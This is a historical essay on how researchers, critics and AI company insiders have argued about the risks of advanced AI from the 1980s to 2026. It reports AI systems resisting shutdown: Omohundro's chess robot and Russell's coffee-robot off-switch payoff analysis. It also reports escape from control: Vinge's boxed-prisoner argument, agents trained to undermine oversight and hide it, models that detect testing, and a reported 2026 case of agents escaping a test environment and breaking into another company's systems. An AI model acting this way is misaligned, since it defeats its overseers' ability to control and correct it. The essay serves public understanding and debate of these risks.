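Nils Nilsson, who had worked on the robot Shakey, expected AI to cause unemployment and wanted people to welcome it. In the 1960s, Herbert Simon had argued that people would keep their jobs because employers would use machines where the machines' advantage was largest. In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, Nilsson (1984) expected AI to drastically reduce the need for human toil, and reasoned that most people would rather spend their time on something other than their present jobs. He thought they feared automation for an economic reason and a psychological one. In a later letter, he explained that the problems to solve were how to distribute income and how people could find rewarding uses for their time.

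Nilsson's forecast drew more scorn than his economics. He had written that many AI scientists expected machines to surpass human mental abilities, "if not in twenty years, then surely in fifty", that is, between 2004 and 2034. *AI's Impact on Employment*, a set of letters in the Winter 1985 issue of AI Magazine, shows how people reacted to such claims at the time. One reader had tried the sentence on friends outside computing, and a typical answer was "They've been watching too much television." David Drager of the University of Pennsylvania called the article a fantasy of the sort AI researchers produce when they want funding. He added that after fifty years of automation, more people had jobs than in the 1930s.

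Joop Schopman of Utrecht agreed that mass unemployment was coming. He said a government would have to tax the owners of automated factories to support everyone else, but the owners would move to a country with lower taxes.

Nilsson replied that workers faced a rigged election, in which they could automate and lose both a dull job and its income, or refuse and keep both. He wanted to add a third option, in which they automated and the extra output paid them an income without a job. He admitted that technologists could supply only half of that option and that society would have to work out the rest. He did not answer Schopman's point about the factory owners, except to note that Schopman offered no solution either.

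Nilsson's priorities stayed the same. In *The Future of Work*, an essay he wrote in retirement, he mentioned other people's fears for human existence but wrote that his own concern was employment.

### Minsky, Moravec and Vinge on machines that surpass people

Marvin Minsky had denied giving Life magazine its 1970 forecast of genius-level machines within a few years, but his own writing shows that he took the danger seriously. He wrote an afterword to *True Names*, Vernor Vinge's 1981 novella about people who live double lives inside a computer network. In the "Society of Mind" version of that afterword, Minsky (1984) predicted that programmers would one day express their intentions in words, gestures or examples instead of writing detailed instructions, and that large intelligent programs would do the programming.

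Minsky saw three risks in this. First, a servant left to choose the means may misread people's goals, and they may not find out until it is too late. Second, people deceive themselves when they say they know what they want but can't quite express it, because nobody has a single set of pure wishes to express. Third, the "ultimate risk" would come when "greedy, lazy, master-minds" built goal-seeking programs that could make themselves more powerful. People would be tempted to do this partly to avoid working out their own desires. It would then take only "the slightest accident of careless design", he wrote, for the machines to put their goals ahead of ours.

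Wiener had already described the risk of a machine misreading a wish in his 1960 lecture, using the same example of the sorcerer's apprentice. Minsky's second risk makes Wiener's advice about giving machines the right purpose harder to follow, because Minsky doubted that people had a single purpose to give. Minsky supported the third risk with examples from science fiction but did not explain why a small mistake would have such a large effect.

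Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed that intelligent machines threatened human existence and thought people should build them anyway. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes the argument from his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that a virus, an asteroid or something worse will strike sooner or later, and that a bigger and more competent culture has a better chance of coping. Because larger disasters are rarer, he argued, a culture that grows quickly enough has "a finite chance of surviving forever".

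The mathematics is sound. If a culture has a 10% chance of destruction in every century, its chance of lasting 50 centuries is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. But if growth halves the danger each century, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance of surviving forever is about 81%. However, Moravec regarded intelligent machines as humanity's children, so a civilisation of robots that remembered us would count as a surviving culture. The calculation therefore doesn't show that human beings would survive, and it leaves out the danger from the machines themselves.

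Vinge was a computer scientist, though not an AI researcher, and was better known for his fiction. In March 1993, he presented his most influential essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In it he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "the human era" would end shortly afterwards. AI enthusiasts had already been predicting this within thirty years for three decades, so he gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

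His argument started from I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and the steady improvement of computer hardware. He reasoned that governments could not prevent the explosion, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else achieves it first.

Vinge also rejected the idea of keeping such a machine locked up and using its answers. He asked readers to imagine being a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have years to devise helpful advice that would also set him free. At that ratio, a year of thinking for the prisoner would last about 32 seconds for the jailers. But a jailer who took a minute to reply would keep the prisoner waiting almost two years, so the prisoner would learn very slowly whether a plan was working. Vinge also argued that rules strict enough to make a machine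 safe would make it less capable, and that competitors would build machines without them.

*Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 2010) introduces Vinge as a man who believes that machines are "about to rule the human race". Vinge was less certain in his essay. He called extinction one possibility and thought there might be worse ones, such as humanlike minds kept as components in larger systems. He also hoped that people might become the superhuman minds by working more closely with computers, and he suggested letting teams of humans and machines enter chess tournaments. He described how he might be wrong, too. If single neurons did far more computing than most experts believed, hardware might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and its progress would level off in the early 2000s.

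### A textbook's question, and the cost of asking it

In 1995, the new textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, raised the subject in its last chapter, in a short passage headed "What if we do succeed?" Russell and Norvig recalled a David Lodge novel in which someone asks a panel of literary theorists what would follow if they were right, and none of them seems to have thought about it. They wrote that AI researchers could be just as confused by the question of what would happen if they succeeded. They described some good and bad possibilities but came to no firm conclusion.

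In the 2003 second edition, they went further and listed the end of the human race among the possible consequences of AI. But they thought robots that adopted their owners' goals would probably serve people, especially if engineers developed them in small steps from existing designs. Minsky had already questioned whether owners could state their goals well enough for this to work. Russell later became much more worried, as his articles show.

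Few researchers had asked the question before, possibly because the field had embarrassed itself with big predictions. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman wrote in 1985 that AI scientists, hungry for research money, had made promises they could not keep, such as automatic translation, and then redefined words like "understanding" to fit what their programs could do. At a 1984 meeting of the main American AI society, Drew McDermott of Yale warned that expectations were too high. In his worst case, Strategic Computing would collapse, AI funding would dry up, and everybody would hurriedly change the names of their research projects. The slump came a few years later. Minsky recalled in Edge's *Smart Machines* that each expert system had worked for only one specialised use and that none had shown common sense. In 2005 the journalist John Markoff wrote in The New York Times that at the low point, some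 computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like wild-eyed dreamers.

This testimony is about promises rather than warnings, and none of these people said they had kept quiet about dangerous machines to protect their careers. The link is therefore an interpretation, but a plausible one, because anyone who warns that machines will overpower us is also predicting that the machines will work. Nilsson's critics accused him of fishing for grants even though he was writing about unemployment. But many researchers probably said nothing because they thought such machines were a long way off. The slumps also did not silence Minsky or Moravec, though both had established reputations to protect them, and a graduate student might have been more careful.

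### Bill Joy and his critics

In April 2000 the magazine Wired published a long essay by Bill Joy, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which brought the subject back to a mass audience. Joy was the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had written important software, but he had not worked on AI.

Joy had been reading Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of reading machines and speech-recognition systems who looked forward to people merging with computers. Joy estimated that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough to make such forecasts come true. His warning also covered genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual molecules, because these, like robotics, could produce things that copy themselves. An engineered germ can spread, unlike a bomb, which explodes once. Nuclear weapons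 also need rare materials and large facilities, while Joy feared that a small group with the right knowledge could misuse the new technologies. He called for "relinquishment," by which scientists would give up some lines of research, as the United States had given up biological weapons.

Computer scientists disputed different steps of this argument. John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the writer Paul Duguid replied that Joy had extrapolated from technology without considering how society responds to it. They argued that people respond to inventions with laws, protests and changed habits, and that public opposition was already holding back genetically modified food. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier disputed the hardware forecast. He argued that faster chips had not produced better software, and that large programs were still so brittle that a Windows crash would probably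 stop the robots before they could destroy humanity. Kurzweil accepted much of Joy's account of the dangers but not the remedy. He thought a broad ban would drive research underground and deprive people of its benefits, so scientists should give up only particular dangerous applications and work on defences. He pointed out that people had learned to contain computer viruses, which also copy themselves.

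Lanier's objection was strong in 2000, but it depended on software staying bad. Brown and Duguid were right that societies react, but reacting takes time, and Joy feared things that spread before anybody can respond. Kurzweil's computer viruses are a poor comparison for the same reason, since a late response can still restore a crashed computer from a backup but cannot revive a dead person. Joy, however, never explained how inspectors could verify that nobody was doing forbidden research on an ordinary computer. The exchange did not settle how likely the dangers were or what to do about them, but it did show that Joy's fears about germs and robots needed separate arguments, because a germ can kill people without being intelligent.

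The robot argument still did not explain why a small mistake in a machine's goals would lead it to work against people, a question Minsky had left open in 1984. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro offered an answer in "The Basic AI Drives". He imagined a capable robot whose only goal was to play good chess. It could not play if somebody switched it off, and it could play better with more computers, so even without hating anyone it would have reasons to resist being switched off and to seize other machines, unless its designers prevented this.

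## Opinion articles and professional reports from 2009 to 2022

In 2008, the main American association of AI researchers, AAAI, convened a panel on the long-term future of the field. AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. The panel's conclusions were reassuring. Over the next few years, some researchers repeated the reassurance in much stronger terms, while others, especially Stuart Russell, argued publicly that it was premature.

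### The AAAI panel

AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, including the chairs. One group considered the pace of AI and the fear of losing control, another considered nearer-term problems, and a third considered law and ethics. After some months of email and phone calls, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had discussed the safety of gene-splicing in 1975. The chairs liked the symbolism but didn't want to make too much of it. The biologists had met during a moratorium on research that was moving very fast, whereas AI scientists openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

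Horvitz and Selman's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (August 2009), described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The panel's group on control suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The panel also wanted more research on how to check the range of things a complex system might do. Among nearer-term risks, members worried about criminals or hostile governments building malware that studied its victims for a long time before acting, and they wanted defences ready before anyone had seen such an attack. They also discussed who would be liable for an autonomous system's mistakes, and machines that pretend to care about people.

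Some members said that researchers still needed to define "intelligence explosion" better to judge how likely one was, which is hard to reconcile with the advice to tell the public it was improbable. The chairs reported no vote and gave little of the reasoning behind the scepticism, so it is unclear how many members were sceptical, or how strongly. At least one member, David McAllester, seems to have disagreed. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* cites a newspaper report that he considered it inevitable that machines would design better versions of themselves.

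Panel members presented their findings at a conference in Pasadena on 15 July 2009. Later that month The New York Times ran an article by John Markoff headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". The headline alone would have left readers believing roughly the opposite of what the panel concluded. In the article, Markoff reported that the scientists had largely discounted the idea of a centralised superintelligence and were more concerned about autonomous weapons, crime and jobs.

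A 2012 book reprinted the chairs' report, still as an interim report. In slides for a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside AI and the panel had found them alarmist. He wrote that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work.

### "It is too far off"

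On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper *The Independent* published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article by four scientists prompted by the Hollywood film *Transcendence*. A version had been online in the United States since April. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They said that AI's short-term effects depend on who controls it, but "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They compared humanity's response to AI to that of people who are told by an alien civilisation that it will arrive in a few decades, and who reply that they will leave the lights on.

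Russell was the only AI scientist among the four writers. Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek were physicists, and the newspaper put Hawking's name in the headline. They complained that little serious research on the problem went on outside four non-profit institutes. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell sat on the advisory board of one of these institutes, as the University of Cambridge (2014) mentioned when it publicised the article. The newspaper's note about the writers left out this connection, though the connection doesn't make their complaint false.

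Andrew Ng became the best-known voice on the other side. He had taught AI at Stanford and led an early deep-learning project at Google, and by then he was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In February 2015, weeks after an open letter had called for research on keeping AI beneficial, he told the news site Fusion that he did not work on keeping AI from becoming evil because it would be like "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". In the interview, which survives as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years and that he did not know how to work productively on anything so distant. His evidence was that translation programs trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime still translated much worse than people, which he took to mean that human-level AI would need significantly different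 algorithms.

This was a modest claim about how one engineer should spend his time, but the version that spread was broader. In *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, Higginbotham (2016) reported Ng's remark at a March 2016 conference that "worrying about killer robots today" was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which implies that nobody should bother. He had made the same comparison at a machine-learning conference in December 2015, with Alpha Centauri in place of Mars. He told the March audience that he didn't object to committees on the subject but did not want to be on one, although he had already been a member of the AAAI panel.

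Ng did expect AI to start replacing jobs within a couple of years, and he suggested a basic income, or paying people to study if Americans would not accept that. He also argued that the fear did damage. In a Quora answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he said that policymakers were already misallocating resources "to address a phantom", but he gave no figures.

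The profession's next official report took a similar position. Horvitz had persuaded Stanford University to host a study of AI that would produce a report every five years for a century. In the founding memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) listed loss of control among the topics and asked what research might reduce the danger, but he also wrote that "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted". He expected the harm from delaying useful AI, in hospitals for example, to keep outweighing the concerns.

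In September 2016, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the report of its first study panel, which had 17 members. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It reported that nobody had built a machine with long-term goals of its own, or was likely to in the near future. It asked governments to pay for more research on fairness, security and privacy, and warned that public fear might slow AI's development or drive it underground, which would also hinder work on safety.

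That verdict is narrower than it looks, because the organisers had asked the panel about life in a typical North American city up to 2030 and had excluded military uses. A person who expected a catastrophe in 2050, or in a war, could have signed the sentence about imminent threats. In one place the panel went further, writing that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible, but it offered no argument for this. The verdict was also not an independent second opinion, because five of the panel's 17 members had served on the AAAI panel, as had four of the seven people on the committee that set its task.

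Russell answered the objection that the risks were too far off by arguing that when to start work on a problem depends on both when it will arrive and how long it will take to solve. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he pointed out that if people learned an asteroid would strike in 2069, they would not wait until 2068 to do something about it. He also proposed replacing Ng's comparison with a better one, in which humanity is already planning to move to Mars but nobody has thought about what people will breathe there.

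If superintelligence is 50 years away and learning to control it takes 30, researchers have 20 years to spare. If it is 300 years away, Ng was right to carry on with his work. But if the 50-year estimate could be off by 25 years in either direction, they may already be late. Such estimates do change: Grace and colleagues found that researchers' combined forecast for machines that outdo people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between their 2022 and 2023 surveys. Ng had a better argument, which Russell's asteroid analogy doesn't apply to. Astronomers know what an asteroid is, but human-level AI might need algorithms that nobody had invented, in which case safety work on the existing ones might turn out to be useless. The two men disagreed about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet, and a forecast of dates can't settle that.

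### Etzioni's poll

In May 2015 the economics blog Marginal Revolution published a list of AI researchers who thought the danger was overblown, including Ng, and Slate Star Codex responded with a list of researchers who took it seriously. Neither list showed how common its view was. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and had served on both the AAAI and the Stanford panels, decided to ask researchers for their views.

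In March 2016, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, who are honoured for about ten years or more of important work in the field. In its only question, Etzioni quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when the Fellows thought we would achieve it. Eighty of them (41%) replied.

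| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and reported in MIT Technology Review on 20 September that 92.5% of the experts put superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. The original headline was "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". The magazine later softened it to say that most experts considered AI less of a threat than readers might think.

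Etzioni's question did not mention threats. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, objected that Etzioni had asked people when superintelligence would come and had reported their answers as if he had asked whether it was dangerous. Russell had taken part in the poll himself and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the unworried. Dafoe and Russell noted that most people also expect the worst of climate change to be more than 25 years off. They added that one could equally combine the first three rows of the results and report that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

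Dafoe and Russell were right to criticize the inference. Russell himself expected superintelligence to come late and feared it anyway, so expecting it late does not imply being unworried about it. It is unknown how many of the other 53 people who gave the same answer also feared it. Dafoe and Russell's evidence that researchers were worried was weaker. They cited Bostrom's earlier survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, to which only 29 replied, and wrote that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would turn out badly for humanity.

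The question also changed when Etzioni described the poll in an interview that autumn, Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*. He said he had asked the Fellows when a computer would be "as smart as people are in the broad sense". That is much easier than outclassing the best human minds in practically every field, so people might well expect it sooner. His description turned a poll about superintelligence into evidence that human-level AI was at least 25 years away.

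Etzioni's own opinion was milder than his headline. He told Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years. In a reply to Dafoe and Russell on 2 November, he apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that they all agreed on the need for data. He did not defend his inference that AI would be no threat if it arrived late.

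### "Machines have no drive to dominate"

Etzioni also argued in 2014 that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy", since it assumes that an intelligent computer will form goals and a will of its own. Arthur Samuel had made much the same argument to Norbert Wiener in 1960. But in 1994 Etzioni and Daniel Weld had published a paper on how software with no will of its own could do harm. Their example was a program that is told to free up disk space and does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

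Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the fullest version of this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published on Scientific American's website on 26 September 2019. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Facebook and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. LeCun and Zador wrote that intelligence is the ability to pursue a goal and does not supply the goal, and that it no more generates a drive for domination than horns do. In their account, animals want to survive because natural selection eliminated those that did not. Among primates like us, intelligence also helped individuals to dominate others, so people tend to think that intelligence and the desire to dominate go together. Orangutans are intelligent too, but they are mostly solitary and the females do not seek dominance. They concluded that AI systems will have whatever goals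 people give them, because these systems never went through natural selection.

Much of this is hard to dispute, and Russell didn't dispute it, but he objected that a machine can be dangerous without such a drive. He had told Vanity Fair in 2017 that a robot told to fetch coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", which is Omohundro's point about the chess robot. When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, Russell replied with a mathematical version of the argument. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the long exchange that followed.

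Russell asked readers to imagine a robot that gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that would switch off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 point and the chance that the human intervenes is *p*, the robot earns 1 − *p* on average by leaving the human alone and 1 by pressing the button. Pressing is better whenever *p* is above zero, even though nobody has programmed the robot with hatred or a survival instinct.

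Zador replied that killing people is risky, because they or their defensive robots would retaliate. In the example, if pressing the button brings a chance *r* that the robot is destroyed first, the robot earns 1 − *r* by pressing and should press only when *r* is smaller than *p*. LeCun said that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build such a machine without safeguards. If the designers subtract a penalty *c* for harming a person, the robot leaves the human alone whenever *c* is larger than *p*, and the designers can make *c* as large as they like. He compared the warning to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, which is true but is why engineers fit brakes.

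Both replies solve the problem as Russell set it, but they also rely on his point that the robot will have a reason to resist unless somebody gives it a stronger reason not to. And a penalty covers only the harms its designers have thought of. Zador himself suggested that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, because it could put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off was one of the things he was trying to prevent.

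LeCun also argued that designers could add new terms to a machine's objective when they noticed bad behaviour, and that a second machine built only to stop the first would beat it if the two had equal computing power. He mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as evidence for his own side, because capable engineers had given the wrong goal to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun could fairly answer that they had noticed and fixed the mistake. The example supports LeCun as long as people can still change the machine, but it doesn't show what would happen if a machine had both a reason and the ability to stop them.

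Bengio, who acted as a kind of referee, thought the dispute was about how much risk was acceptable. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, and that Russell would not. The figure was only illustrative, but with nearly eight billion people alive in 2019, a 0.1% chance of everyone dying means an expected loss of nearly eight million lives. Bengio himself thought a solution was likely but not certain. He worried more that a person or company would release a dangerous system out of greed or stupidity, which no argument about the instincts of machines can rule out.

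LeCun ended by saying that until someone had the beginnings of a design for such machines, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". This was Ng's objection again, and it was stronger than the argument about instincts. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* concluded that few people had changed their minds and that there was confusion on both sides. LeCun and Ng were still playing down the danger in 2023.

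### "It distracts from present harms"

Ng, Etzioni, LeCun and Zador all complained that the fear of killer machines drew attention from real problems, mostly jobs and weapons. Ng had called the hype "an unnecessary distraction" in *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, an interview with Garling (2015), and asked for a serious conversation about America's 3.5 million truck drivers instead. Other researchers, who did not share Ng's optimism about the industry, made the same complaint on behalf of people AI was already harming. Kate Crawford, who studied the social effects of AI at Microsoft, wrote in The New York Times in June 2016 that the people speaking loudest about superintelligence were affluent white men, for whom a superior machine was perhaps the biggest threat imaginable. Other people, she argued, had to deal with biased software in policing,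 hiring and advertising.

The best-known evidence came in 2018 from Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist at MIT, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft. For *Gender Shades*, they collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and used them to test three companies' programs for telling men from women. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini wrote about the findings in The New York Times that June and warned against police use of face recognition. When she and Deborah Raji repeated the test, the three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

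This is a real advantage of working on present harms. Researchers can measure the damage, publish the number and see whether it falls, and nobody can yet do that for the loss of control over a machine that doesn't exist. (Better accuracy did not remove the objection to police surveillance, and an accurate system may even make surveillance more effective.)

In March 2021 Gebru published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and two others. The paper was about language models, programs that learn to predict text and so can produce it. They argued that ever larger models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudices from more web text than anyone could inspect, and write so fluently that readers imagine a mind behind the words. Weizenbaum had seen people do this with ELIZA in the 1960s. Gebru had been working at Google,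 whose managers asked for the paper to be withdrawn or for the employees' names to be removed. She left in December 2020. She says Google fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. The dispute brought the paper far more publicity than its arguments alone would have, and showed that researchers could put their jobs at greater risk by criticising their company's current products than by speculating about distant ones.

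In June 2022 a Google engineer said that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. Gebru and her co-author Margaret Mitchell wrote in The Washington Post that they had warned Google that people would believe this. They wanted engineers to build models for particular tasks, test them on those tasks, and stop claiming to be creating a superior intelligence. By then the profession's own reports had moved some way towards their view. In 2021 Stanford's second panel, led by Michael Littman, listed discrimination in medicine and disinformation among the most pressing dangers of AI.

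This evidence of harm does not show that concern about the far future had reduced the attention paid to present harms. Nobody in this debate had measured that effect, and Russell and his co-authors had complained in 2014 that hardly anyone was working on the far future at all. Russell also denied that the two problems were separate. In the 2019 exchange he cited software that maximised clicks, and a program that had mislabelled photographs of black people, as examples of machines with badly chosen objectives, the same fault he feared in more powerful machines. But the problems need different remedies, such as audits for face-recognition programs that mistake women for men, and a theory of off switches for future systems that might disable their own. Neither remedy would solve the other problem, so the two causes compete where money or regulators' time is limited.

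Gebru made the argument about money directly in Wired on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. She criticized effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donors can do the most good, whose wealthy backers had taken up the risk of an all-powerful AI as a cause. She pointed out that some of the same people had funded OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which were building the large models she objected to. That funding is a good reason to ask what such donors achieved, but it has no bearing on whether Russell was right about the coffee robot.

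## Interviews, essays and resignations from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 extinction became an ordinary interview question for AI researchers. In 2015 Andrew Ng had been able to dismiss the subject by comparing it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. By May 2023 millions of people had talked to ChatGPT, and Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers. That month hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an essay by campaigners against building superintelligence, points out that the three most cited living AI scientists, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, all signed it. Sutskever was then OpenAI's chief scientist, so the warning was now also coming from inside the AI companies.

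Interviewers asked researchers for a number that became known as p(doom). Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, explains it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some speakers mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Among the answers Scribner collected, the highest was 99.99%, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, and the lowest came from Yann LeCun, who considered doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton, who gave 10–20%, told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Unless a speaker defines doom and gives a deadline, readers can learn little more from a p(doom) than how worried the speaker is.

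### How insiders began to speak

At first, many of the public statements came from chief executives. In January 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, an executive without a research record, told an interviewer that the bad case for AI was "lights out for all of us". Speaking out was riskier for employees. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned and wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The news site Vox reported the same week that OpenAI had made departing staff promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the rule within days. Leike joined Anthropic, which had a reputation for caution.

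Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is also an AI researcher who has worked in the field since 2014 and was studying its risks by 2016. In January 2026 he published a 38-page essay warning the public about AI. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) summarised its subject as a "real danger" of civilisation-level damage from superhuman intelligence.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, followed on 6 September 2026 with a blog post, "An Alien Mind". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment is the problem of giving machines the right purpose, which Norbert Wiener had raised long before. Pachocki's post appeared two days before the resignation that made the subject front-page news.

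### Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' replies

On 8 September, Pacific time, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

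Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reprints the Coxon post that drew the most argument, in which he wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over. He said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people express fear.

One employee's account of colleagues' private views is weak evidence by itself, but some of those colleagues soon confirmed it under their own names. Less than 90 minutes after that post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called the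 fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more cautious. He had no probability for literal extinction, but he saw many ways for AI to go badly and thought humanity would need luck to avoid them all.

These replies show that Coxon had not invented the fear, but they can't show how common it was. Employees who thought Coxon was talking nonsense had less reason to say so in public, and Zeteo was collecting warnings.

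Other people also shortened Hubinger's deadline when they repeated it, from ten years (2036) to the end of the decade (2030). The software developer paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, wrote that Hubinger put the chance of extinction at over 10% "this decade", and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* described him as echoing Coxon's claim about the end of the decade. Scribner instead understated the warning, reporting that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of extinction, a claim so weak that LeCun could accept it.

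Coxon explained himself the next day to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, two months short of owning his shares, so he said he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, though he still owned a stake in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would have to do so later. He thought the companies sometimes justified racing with "excessive paranoia" about each other and about China. On CNN he said that he was more afraid of AI making itself more intelligent than of what current models could do.

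When Coxon called the companies irresponsible, he was therefore talking mostly about where they were heading. He had worked inside them for three years, which made him a good witness to how his colleagues talked and how models behaved in testing. He said the models now routinely detected that they were being tested. His experience gave him less authority on what a superintelligence would do, since nobody had seen one.

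His thread reached far more people than earlier resignations had. By paddo's count, it had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's.

### Christiano's estimate of near-term risk

Paul Christiano published his statement on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, but he wrote it because he was joining OpenAI's non-profit board. He had led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

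Christiano's argument began with AI doing AI research. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to fully automate this research within 18 months, and he thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. After that, every improvement in AI would also provide more and better automated researchers. This is I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, and it faces the old objection that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Christiano called the evidence "very uncertain" but thought it suggested that the feedback might be strong enough to overcome that problem and shortages of computing power. In that case, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the field had made in nearly a decade.

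He then described how companies train AI agents by rewarding them for success and letting them find ways to maximise their reward. An agent trained like this might learn to undermine human control and hide what it had done, much as Stuart Russell's imaginary coffee robot had a reason to stop people from switching it off. Coxon, Christiano and Amodei all cited recent incidents as evidence that such behaviour was no longer hypothetical. The best known occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems.

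In a footnote, Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. For both figures to hold, the risk in the second and third years must average about 6% a year:

1 − (0.96 × 0.94 × 0.94) = 0.15

So he expected the danger to grow. He said the numbers were a way of stating his beliefs, not the output of a model.

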